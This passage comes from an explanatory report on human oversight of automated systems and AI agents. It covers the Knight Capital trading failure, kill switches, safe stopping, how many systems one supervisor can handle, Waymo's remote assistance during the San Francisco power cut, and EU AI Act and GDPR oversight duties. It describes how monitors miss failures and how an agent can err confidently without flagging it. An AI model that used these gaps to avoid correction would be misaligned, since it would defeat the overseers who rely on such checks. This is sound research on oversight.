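The shop can shorten the steps. An automatic alarm might cut detection from 25 minutes to five, and a supervisor with authority to stop payments wouldn't need to spend four minutes reaching the manager. The shop can also lengthen the time to harm by holding every payment for an hour. The first bad refund, from 10 a.m., would then not go out until 11 a.m., which is 20 minutes after the supervisor pressed stop. But honest customers would wait an hour longer, and the supervisor would have to watch the agent's decisions instead of the payments, because the payments would go out an hour late.

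An action also has to take effect in time. The Washington controller's last instruction didn't, because the helicopter crew never heard its key words.

Some machines act too fast for anyone to intervene in time. Manheim and Homewood give the example of engine fuel-injection pumps, which engineers control through limits built in beforehand. This works because the engineers can describe every situation in which the limits have to apply, whereas the supervisor of a general-purpose software agent cannot.

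### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million through a software fault, although its senior staff saw the effects almost at once. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

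Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller orders and send them to stock exchanges. The router's servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

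In July 2012 Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. On the eighth server, the flag still switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter.

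#### The emails and the screen

Some orders for the new program arrived before the market opened. An internal system sent staff 97 emails, starting at about 8:01 a.m., that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. Staff had almost an hour and a half before trading started, which was probably enough time to find the missed server or switch it off.

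After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept sending small orders for each one, no matter how many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes it sent millions of orders, resulting in four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of other shares it had sold but didn't have.

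Senior staff quickly noticed large positions building up in one account at the opening. But the account held positions from several sources, and staff couldn't quickly tell where these had come from. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms and didn't display the account's limit, so the person watching had to know it already. The screen also fell behind during heavy trading.

The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. If the unwanted positions built up evenly, they grew by about $148 million a minute and passed the limit in about a second.

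#### The fix that made it worse

Knight had no procedure for such an incident and relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders then switched on Power Peg on those servers as well.

The final loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of trading. At that rate, even a team that found the fault and stopped the router within five minutes would have lost about $50 million. Knight's staff could have prevented the loss by reading the emails before 9:30, but once trading began they could only reduce it. They would have reduced it most by disconnecting the router first and finding the cause afterwards. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to do that.

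The 97 emails must have looked less important among everything else in the inbox that morning than they do in an enforcement order that lists every missed warning together. The lack of an automatic stop is harder to excuse. Knight already had one that shut down some of another trading group's strategies when they exceeded a loss limit. Ten months earlier, the firm had also lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its systems used leftover test data to quote prices, and it fixed that system without considering whether others could also send bad orders.

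### Limits, alarms and kill switches in trading

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that look mistaken because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others. Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

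In their reviews, Knight's staff listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, but didn't consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

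The European Union's technical standards for algorithmic trading, published in 2017, give more detail on live monitoring. Firms need preset limits on the price, value and number of orders, and a limit on repeated trading that, once reached, shuts the system down until a designated person switches it back on. While a trading program is running, both the trader in charge and a separate risk team must monitor it in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of the event. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its orders that haven't yet resulted in trades.

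Each part covers a different stretch of time. A preset limit can block an order in a fraction of a second, even if no one understands why the order is wrong. The alert is for trouble that stays within the limits or that a badly chosen limit lets through. Five seconds is fast for a person, but in that time Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $12 million on average. The kill function then stops further orders while people investigate.

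Cancelling orders can't reverse trades already made. If Knight had cancelled every outstanding order at 9:40, it would still have held whatever it had bought by then, and would have lost money if prices fell.

### What happens after the stop?

Stopping a system helps only if it leaves the system in a safe state, one in which it does no further damage. Pausing the refund agent may not be enough. If the supervisor stops it after it has paid a customer but before it has recorded the payment, it may pay the same customer again when it restarts. The stop button should therefore let the agent finish recording the current claim, or make it check the bank's records before resuming.

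Foster notes that operating systems treat ending a program as an event and have no way to weigh the damage an interruption may do. This matters more with agents that carry out long tasks. For example, a coding agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave half the records in the old location and half in the new one.

#### Going back to the old version

After a stop, the usual repair is a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier version that worked. Knight tried a kind of rollback when it removed the new code from its seven good servers, but this failed because the rest of the system had changed. Incoming orders now carried a flag that the old software interpreted differently.

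The refund shop could make a milder version of this mistake by restoring last week's instructions. The agent would stop misreading the new line in the returns policy, but it would also stop applying that line. Before relying on a rollback, the shop should test it on copies of current claims with payment disabled. A rollback fixes only the agent, so the shop would still have to recover the wrong payments.

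#### The price of a needless stop

Stopping costs something even when the alarm turns out to be false. If S is the cost of a stop and L is the damage a real fault would do while someone investigates, the shop should stop first when the chance p that the alarm is real satisfies

p > S/L

If an investigation takes 30 minutes, pausing payments until it ends delays about 42 customers. If the shop values each delay at 10 cents, the pause costs about $4. A fault that loses $2,000 a day does about $42 of damage in half an hour, so a pause is worthwhile if the alarm has at least a 10% chance of being real. If the alarm concerns leaked addresses, and half an hour of leaks would cost $10,000, a 1 in 2,400 chance justifies a pause. The shop can work out these thresholds beforehand for each type of alarm, so the supervisor doesn't have to do it while payments are going out.

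When to stop a system also depends on the harm stopping it could do. Disconnecting Knight's router needlessly would have held up customers' trades, and a hospital that shuts down a working alarm system may put patients at risk. The people who set a stop rule should know how stopping the system would affect everyone who depends on it.

#### When the system can't stop

Switching off an aircraft in flight does not make it safe. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a company paper about AI for safety-critical engineering, describes an established alternative called the Simplex architecture. A sophisticated but unverified controller normally runs the system, while a simpler, verified controller stands by. A separate decision module hands control to the simpler one when the system approaches the limits of known safe conditions.

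The system has to hand over to the simpler controller before it reaches the edge of safe operation, because that controller needs time and room to recover. If an aircraft needs 20 seconds to turn away from another, switching ten seconds before a collision is too late. But switching too early gives up the better controller's performance when there was no danger.

The refund shop could use the same idea to avoid closing completely while the agent is off. A simple program could pay claims under $50 if the warehouse confirms the goods came back, and hold everything else for a clerk. Many customers would still get their money that day, and the program wouldn't have to interpret the returns policy.

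### How many systems can one person handle?

A person who supervises several systems has less time for each. In the early 2000s the robotics researchers Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed a simple way to estimate the limit, which they called fan-out:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a system runs acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs for each intervention. While the first system runs by itself for NT minutes, the person can help NT/IT others, which makes NT/IT + 1 systems in total.

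In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis, each car requests help once every ten hours, and each request takes two minutes. The fan-out is 600/2 + 1 = 301 cars per person, so the fleet keeps about ten people busy. Counting the work directly gives the same result, because 3,000 cars send 300 requests an hour, which take 600 minutes to handle, or ten people working full time.

Ten people would not be enough in practice, because requests arrive at irregular times and a team with no spare capacity falls further and further behind. According to standard queueing theory, which assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length, 11 people would keep the average car waiting about 80 seconds. With 12 people the wait falls to under 30 seconds, and with 15 to about two seconds. The last three people added would often be idle, and a manager who looked only at how busy they were might cut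 their jobs.

The interaction time (IT) must also include the time it takes to understand the situation. If an agent needs an extra minute to work out where the car is and what is blocking it, IT rises to three minutes, the fan-out falls to 201, and the fleet needs 15 people before allowing for slack. In studying people who controlled several unmanned aircraft, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell also counted the time vehicles spend waiting for attention, and got substantially lower estimates of how many one person could manage.

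#### Answering a request or watching the car

Fan-out of this kind counts cars that send requests, so it doesn't measure how many cars a person could watch. If someone had 43 cars on screen and looked at each for ten seconds in turn, each car would go unwatched for about seven minutes at a time. At 30 miles an hour, it could travel three and a half miles between looks. The person would probably miss a car about to hit a cyclist.

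One person can serve many more cars by answering requests, but this depends on each car's software detecting when it needs help. If the software makes a mistake with high confidence, it sends no request. The refund agent has the same weakness. It might pass unclear claims to a clerk, but on the Tuesday when it misread the policy, it would not have passed on any of the mistaken refunds, because it classed those claims as clear.

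### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, keeps about 70 remote-assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time and had about 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent. Some of the cars may be parked or charging, and the 70 agents include specialists who deal with collisions and the police, so this ratio isn't a measured fan-out.

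The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) questioned seven companies about remote assistance and published Waymo's more detailed reply. Waymo's agents respond to requests from a car's software rather than watching cars for problems. An agent usually answers within seconds, then returns to a shared pool to wait for the next request from any car. Tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The software stays in control of the driving and can reject the advice. If the connection fails, the software is supposed to find a place to pull over.

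Waymo keeps collision avoidance in the car, so it doesn't rely on people for the fastest dangers. It reports a median one-way transmission delay of about 150 milliseconds for remote agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. Such delays would be a serious concern for someone steering remotely, but they matter less for someone answering a question about a blocked lane.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that none of the seven companies would disclose how often its staff help. Waymo's other figures imply an upper limit on that help. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes of work a week, and the cars complete more than 400,000 paid trips in that time, so agents can spend at most about 1.8 minutes on the average trip, even if they are always busy. Waymo also told the senator that in the vast majority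 of cases the car resolves its own question before an agent answers.

People can also give wrong answers. Markey's report cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The case shows that the software doesn't always reject bad advice, but one case can't show how often this happens.

### The San Francisco power cut

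On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent before crossing. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that the cars wait at the intersection until an agent responds, which means an agent had to approve each of those crossings.

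According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but their requests for confirmation spiked, creating a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, including the views of its police, fire and emergency departments. This account fits with the other one.

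| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic signals go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation where the power cut began and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking the way | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal | Waymo |
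| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car, and arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service | Waymo |
| 6–8 p.m. | Reports of trouble with driverless cars reach their peak | SFMTA |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, they couldn't proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for ordinary congestion, so it overstates the number caused by dark signals.

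The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thinks the true number was higher, because its staff were busy with the emergency. It also warns that its records weren't meant to measure the cars' effect and that the power cut alone caused many delays. The blocked ambulance is clearer evidence than the totals, because a dispatch record ties that delay to a particular car.

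Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after requests surged. But traffic signals had been going dark since noon, so Waymo would have had up to five hours of warning if it had treated the number of dark signals as an alarm. Its cars had no notable trouble in those first hours, which probably made the situation look manageable.

Stopping the service didn't immediately make the streets safe either, because the cars already out still had to park or return to a depot. The reports peaked after the suspension. A car stopped at the kerb is safe, but one stopped in an intersection may block an ambulance even if its own passengers are safe.

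#### The same surge in the invented fleet

Suppose 750 of the 3,000 hypothetical cars request help at the same moment, and 20 people are on duty, twice as many as the normal work requires. The requests need 1,500 minutes of work, so the staff take 75 minutes to clear them, and the average car waits more than half an hour.

That estimate assumes the other 2,250 cars need no help. Their normal requests would occupy seven or eight people, leaving about 12 to handle the surge, which would then last two hours. The estimate also assumes that each car requests help only once. A car that gets through one dark intersection soon reaches another, and the fan-out falls as the time between requests shortens.

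| Situation | Time between a car's requests | Fan-out | People fully occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day, all 3,000 cars | 10 hours | 301 | About 10 |
| Power cut, 750 cars | 1 hour | 31 | About 24 |
| Power cut, 750 cars | 10 minutes | 6 | 125 |

In the last case, 20 people would never catch up while the power was out. Even if each car sent only one request, the company would need 250 people to answer all 750 within six minutes. It won't pay 250 people to wait for a power cut, so it has to reduce the number of requests or cars.

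### When many systems fail together

A fan-out estimate based on average days assumes that systems need help at different times. Waymo's cars needed help at the same time because they had the same instructions and met the same dark signals. More agents would have shortened the queue, but Waymo couldn't have used the average number of requests per car to predict how long the queue might get.

Software faults spread in the same way. Grosvenor and colleagues cite experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main worry about shared failures is a software fault in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs, so that one fault doesn't disable them all. A taxi company is unlikely to develop two independent driving systems, but it can install an update on a few cars and wait before updating the rest. This trial can reveal a fault only if it includes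 the conditions that trigger it. Knight also installed its new code in stages over several days, but the orders that would reveal the missed server didn't arrive until 1 August.

A company might run a copy of the refund agent for each of 20 shops. If each copy develops a fault once in 100 days on average, and the faults are independent, the supervisor handles one about every five days. Each fault takes two hours to sort out, so the supervisor could easily take on more shops. But an update to the underlying model by its provider could make all 20 agents start to misread their policies on the same morning. The supervisor would then have 40 hours of work, and the last shop would wait a week for help unless one button could pause every agent.

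Backup arrangements can fail in the same surge. San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At a later city hearing summarised by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised and said the surge in assistance requests had also delayed answers on the hotline. If the hotline had had its own staff, dispatchers would not have had to wait behind those requests.

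Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. One person can then answer a question for hundreds of cars at once. This is a sensible response to a surge, but it gives up some individual checks, and marking the wrong region would also affect hundreds of cars. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available taxis if necessary. That works best when the workload grows gradually, because a car already stuck in an intersection still needs an answer.

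These arrangements will matter more as fleets grow. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* cites an October 2026 Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer per car, because its software requests help less often per mile as it improves. That is a good reason to hire fewer people for normal days, but the size of a surge in help requests depends on how many cars are in the affected area and how their software handles uncertain situations.

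In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cut the power and the phone network together, so the cars would have to clear the road without an agent's help. San Francisco has asked the state to require each company to have an emergency plan that grows with its fleet and to rehearse it with the city.

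## What does the law require?

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed rules on overseeing AI systems. Most of them require a way to turn the system off or a periodic review. The Act's clearest requirement that people approve a decision before it is acted on applies only to systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Other laws differ in what oversight they require and who must provide it.

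| Rule | What a person must be able to do | Type | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Understand, override and stop a high-risk system | Switch | The provider, through design |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Confirm a biometric match, with a second person, before anyone acts on it | Gate | The provider designs for it, the deployer carries it out |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Monitor a high-risk system and suspend it if it presents a risk | Switch and periodic review | The deployer |
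| AI Act, Article 72 | Analyse data on how the system performs after sale | Periodic review | The provider |
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Take a real part in a serious decision, or reconsider it on request | Gate, or review of a single case | The organisation that makes the decision |
| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Exercise "appropriate" judgment over the use of force | Depends on the weapon | The Defense Department |
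| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Approve high-stakes actions and monitor the rest | Gate for some actions | Nobody, because it is voluntary |

The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety part of a product, that other EU laws already regulate, or if it is intended for one of eight sensitive areas such as education and justice. Gardhouse and colleagues note that an AI agent isn't necessarily high-risk. The refund agent almost certainly isn't, so the shop could leave it unmonitored without breaching these articles.

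If the shop built a similar agent to sort job applications, the oversight duties would apply. The shop might be both provider and deployer, because Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) lists creating an agent to sift CVs as one way an organisation becomes a provider.

Having a clerk approve each of the hiring agent's decisions wouldn't exempt the shop from these rules. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk. Arthur Cox, a law firm, explains that a person's involvement doesn't change the system's intended purpose or area of use.

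### A system that people can stop

Article 14 mainly places duties on providers. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, providers must make it possible for overseers to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. Overseers must also have a stop button, or something similar, that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". A button that stopped the hiring agent halfway through a batch of rejection letters might not meet this requirement.

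Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each output. Baum and Laux therefore interpret Article 14 as requiring a switch and a person who is prepared and in a position to use it.

Article 14 also covers systems that only make recommendations and leave the final decision to a person. So a company that has a person approve each decision must still comply with Article 14, and that person may also have to serve as the overseer. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but warn that people who take part in a process can lose the critical distance needed to oversee it. They suggest adding an independent overseer who looks at patterns across many decisions.

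Providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, but research on monitoring gives little reason to think that awareness is enough. Experts become complacent too, and telling people to pay attention did little to help those watching Mackworth's clock. The article sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

The EU AI Act doesn't set how often a person must check a high-risk system. Oversight has to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so the provider has to justify its choice. This flexibility makes sense for a law that covers both exam grading and medical devices, but it makes a breach harder to prove.

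### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) sets a much more specific rule for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Either person can block a false match by refusing to confirm it. But if each caught only 13.6% of false matches, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the two together would catch about 25%, assuming their mistakes were unrelated. They would catch fewer if the second person knew the first one's decision and tended to agree with it. The article requires them to verify "separately" but doesn't specify whether the second may see the first one's answer.

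EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

Article 26 partly fills the gap for police who search recorded footage. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. When they use such a system to search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they generally need authorisation from a judge or from an administrative authority whose binding decision a court can review. They can get it beforehand or within 48 hours, but only a request made beforehand allows the search to be blocked before it begins. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to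 it.

### Monitoring by the deployer and the provider

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If deployers have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

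A deployer that rarely checks its AI system is unlikely to find a reason to suspend it. The main safeguard is the provider's instructions, which can specify how closely to monitor the system. Lawmakers can be more exact, as in the EU's trading rules, which require alerts within five seconds.

Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months if they control them. That is enough for a weekly audit but may be too short to reveal slow drift, such as the US veterans' algorithm's decline over several years.

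Article 72 requires providers to keep checking a system after selling it. They must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" performance data throughout the system's lifetime (Springlex, *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan*, 2024). Some of this data may come from deployers, which can help a provider notice a fault that fifty customers have each met only once. As with the FDA's draft advice on medical devices, the provider needs a monitoring plan, but the law doesn't set an error rate at which the provider must act.

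Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these oversight duties fit AI agents poorly, because companies design agents to work largely without people. They also think the Act relies on a deployed system having clear boundaries and fairly stable risks. An agent that chooses its own tools and plans may have neither. A defender of the Act could answer that Article 14 already ties oversight to a system's autonomy, so a more independent agent needs stronger measures. But the provider still has to work out those measures with little official guidance so far.

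### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July lawmakers postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the eight sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers delayed them partly because the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply weren't ready.

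A system already on the market when Article 14 starts to apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model, so a company could start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and continue selling identical copies for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

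The exemption depends on a system's design, which is convenient for lawyers because they can check whether a design has changed. But a system can get worse while its design stays the same, as all four hospital systems that Kopanitsa studied did. An old hiring tool could therefore get much worse and still keep its exemption.

It is less clear when Article 72 starts to apply. The Omnibus postpones three sections of the Act, and Article 72 isn't in any of them. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore treats the provider's monitoring duty as having applied since 2 August 2026 for many regulated products. If that is right, providers already have to monitor whether their systems meet requirements that don't yet bind them. The rules defining which systems are high-risk are also postponed, so a provider might argue that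 it has nothing to monitor.

*High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission's May draft covers only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the duties themselves will follow. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. Lawmakers dropped an earlier plan to make such a template binding, to give providers more flexibility. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has produced its own advice on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*, based on the 2024 text.

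### The right to a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan would normally count, but refusing a $42 refund probably wouldn't.

An organisation can comply by having a human reviewer take a real part in the decision, which means the reviewer must approve each decision before it takes effect. It may also automate the decision fully if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person affected has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person affected can demand human intervention, give their own view, and contest the result.

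That second route doesn't fit neatly into Baum and Laux's scheme. The software decides by default, so the reviewer doesn't have to approve each decision before it takes effect. But the reviewer reconsiders one past decision, whereas the asynchronous overseer in their scheme corrects what the system will do next.

#### When good monitoring isn't enough

Suppose a bank's software refuses 4,000 loans a year, 40 of them wrongly. An auditor rereads a random 5% of the refusals, finds two mistakes, and correctly reports that the software is right 99% of the time. The other 38 people wrongly refused still have no loan, and nobody has reviewed their cases. The audit may help future applicants, but it gives these 38 no chance to explain themselves or have the decision changed.

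Having a supervisor monitor the system in real time doesn't solve this either. If the supervisor watches the bank's totals all day but doesn't intervene when the software refuses an applicant, the software has still made that decision without them.

The right to intervention, by contrast, helps only people who use it. If one in ten of the 40 wrongly refused applicants asks for a review, at most four get their loan that way. The reviewer may also correct each case without noticing that the same fault caused them all. The bank needs monitoring to find the pattern and individual review to repair the damage to each applicant.

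#### The credit score

A process may fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person makes the final decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. SCHUFA supplies the score, and a bank decides whether to lend. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it.

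This is the boundary problem from Manheim and Homewood's factory example. A bank employee may be in the loop if "the decision" is the bank's refusal, but nobody is if it is the credit score. The ruling prevents a credit agency from escaping the rule just by leaving the final step to someone else, and it can put the duty on a company the applicant has never dealt with.

Baum and Laux argue that a good switch under the AI Act may protect people better than the gate that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require, because human approval of each decision can be a formality. This is a fair point about average results, but a rejected applicant still has a claim about their own case, even if people are better protected on average.

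### What a regulator counts as effective

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, lists four conditions for good oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), adopted from earlier research. The overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the system's decisions, real authority to overrule them, and intentions that fit the job. The document isn't a legal interpretation, but it is a useful guide to what one regulator looks for.

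Polish job centres show how the condition about authority can go unmet even when each office has a human overseer on paper. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. The rules allowed advisers to change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do it. Some local managers discouraged or even banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

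An overseer's intentions are harder to check. The EDPS cites experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If that is typical, a bank can't rely on an employee to protect applicants unless it makes clear that this is part of the job.

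The EDPS considers sampling practical for large numbers of decisions but warns that it detects harm late and may miss errors in the cases nobody reads. It recommends samples that represent different groups, with heavier sampling where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also supports planted failures, which airport security already uses. Software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately shows screeners whether they caught each one. The refund shop's fake claims would work in much the same way.

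### Weapons and Singapore's agents

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, covers autonomous weapons. Its latest revision, from January 2023, was still current in spring 2026. Under the directive, semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets a person has selected, while human-supervised weapons can act without that approval but have a person monitoring them who can stop them.

The directive doesn't require either. Its general standard is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can do this by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling each shot. Weapons must also stop or ask for further instructions if they can't complete an engagement within the time and area their commanders set in advance.

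Senior officials must approve most weapons that select their own targets, both before development and again before use. However, the directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attack. Waiting for approval could get the people on the base killed, but these weapons are also among those that give operators the least time to intervene. The C-RAM operator, for example, has half a second to use a veto, which may be too little to halt the weapon. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need, though the defense act for the 2026 fiscal year now requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

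Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access, require human approval at important points such as irreversible actions, monitor the agent in use, and check whether the human oversight works. These measures would suit the refund shop better than the AI Act does, but no customer could enforce them.

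### Protection or blame?

Some researchers think that oversight duties can do harm by making a person answerable for a machine they can't control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that people generally can't provide the oversight that policies require, and that such policies make it easier to justify using flawed systems. He thinks agencies should produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

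The EDPS shares part of this worry. It says overseers shouldn't become "convenient scapegoats", and that companies may skimp on testing if they expect a person to catch the errors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many went out without proper review. Managers had set targets for how many to issue, and blaming the employees wouldn't change those targets.

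Defenders of oversight duties can point out that the AI Act places them on the provider and the deployer. The provider has to build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer has to give its overseers training, authority and support. The articles that set these duties don't make the overseer personally responsible for the system's failures. An overseer who had no training, authority or support could argue that the employer broke the law.

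That is a good answer to the claim that the Act itself shifts blame onto supervisors, but an employer or a prosecutor could still do so under other rules. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, although investigators had faulted both.

In reply, the EDPS would keep human oversight but change how organisations investigate its failures. If someone misses an alert, investigators should ask how many alerts that person had to deal with and whether the procedures helped. The EDPS also describes a proposal by Laux to design oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be biased or mistaken. Organisations would rotate overseers, have several people take important decisions together, and publish test results showing whether their oversight works.

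Published tests would make it harder to shift blame onto individual reviewers. If the bank had planted wrong refusals in its queue and found that reviewers with 14 seconds per case missed most of them, it couldn't plausibly blame the next wrong refusal that got through on one careless employee.

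## When is monitoring enough, and when must each decision be approved?

The EU's rules tie oversight to risk but mostly leave companies to work out what that means for a particular system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is slightly more specific. Because people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, it recommends combining approval, live monitoring and batch review according to how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. A shop owner who followed this advice would still have to decide which refunds need individual approval, and that depends on what monitoring needs to work.

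### What monitoring depends on

Monitoring is useless unless somebody can recognise a failure, an ability Manheim and Homewood call the "sine qua non" of all oversight. Gaube and colleagues explain that signs of failure have to reach overseers in time, and that overseers have to notice them and distinguish them from harmless signs. Some work produces no useful signs. Manheim and Homewood point out that when a language model changes code in a complex program, even the program's developers often don't understand the effects, so watching the changes as they happen achieves little. Automated tests may catch some of the errors. Approving each change wouldn't solve the problem, because a developer who can't recognise a bad change will approve it.

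Somebody also has to stop the system before serious harm becomes permanent. How long they have depends largely on whether people can undo the harm or compensate for it. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that rolling an agent back may be impossible after an irreversible action. Compensation is harder to judge, because the company judging it often didn't suffer the harm. The shop may think a wrongly refused $42 claim is cheap to correct, but nobody will correct it if the customer never complains. A harm should count as repairable only if the person who suffered it will get the repair.

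Some acts would do so much damage that even a tiny error rate is too high. Suppose each of the refund agent's decisions carries a one-in-a-million chance of publishing the whole customer list. The agent makes 730,000 decisions a year, so the chance of at least one leak within the year is

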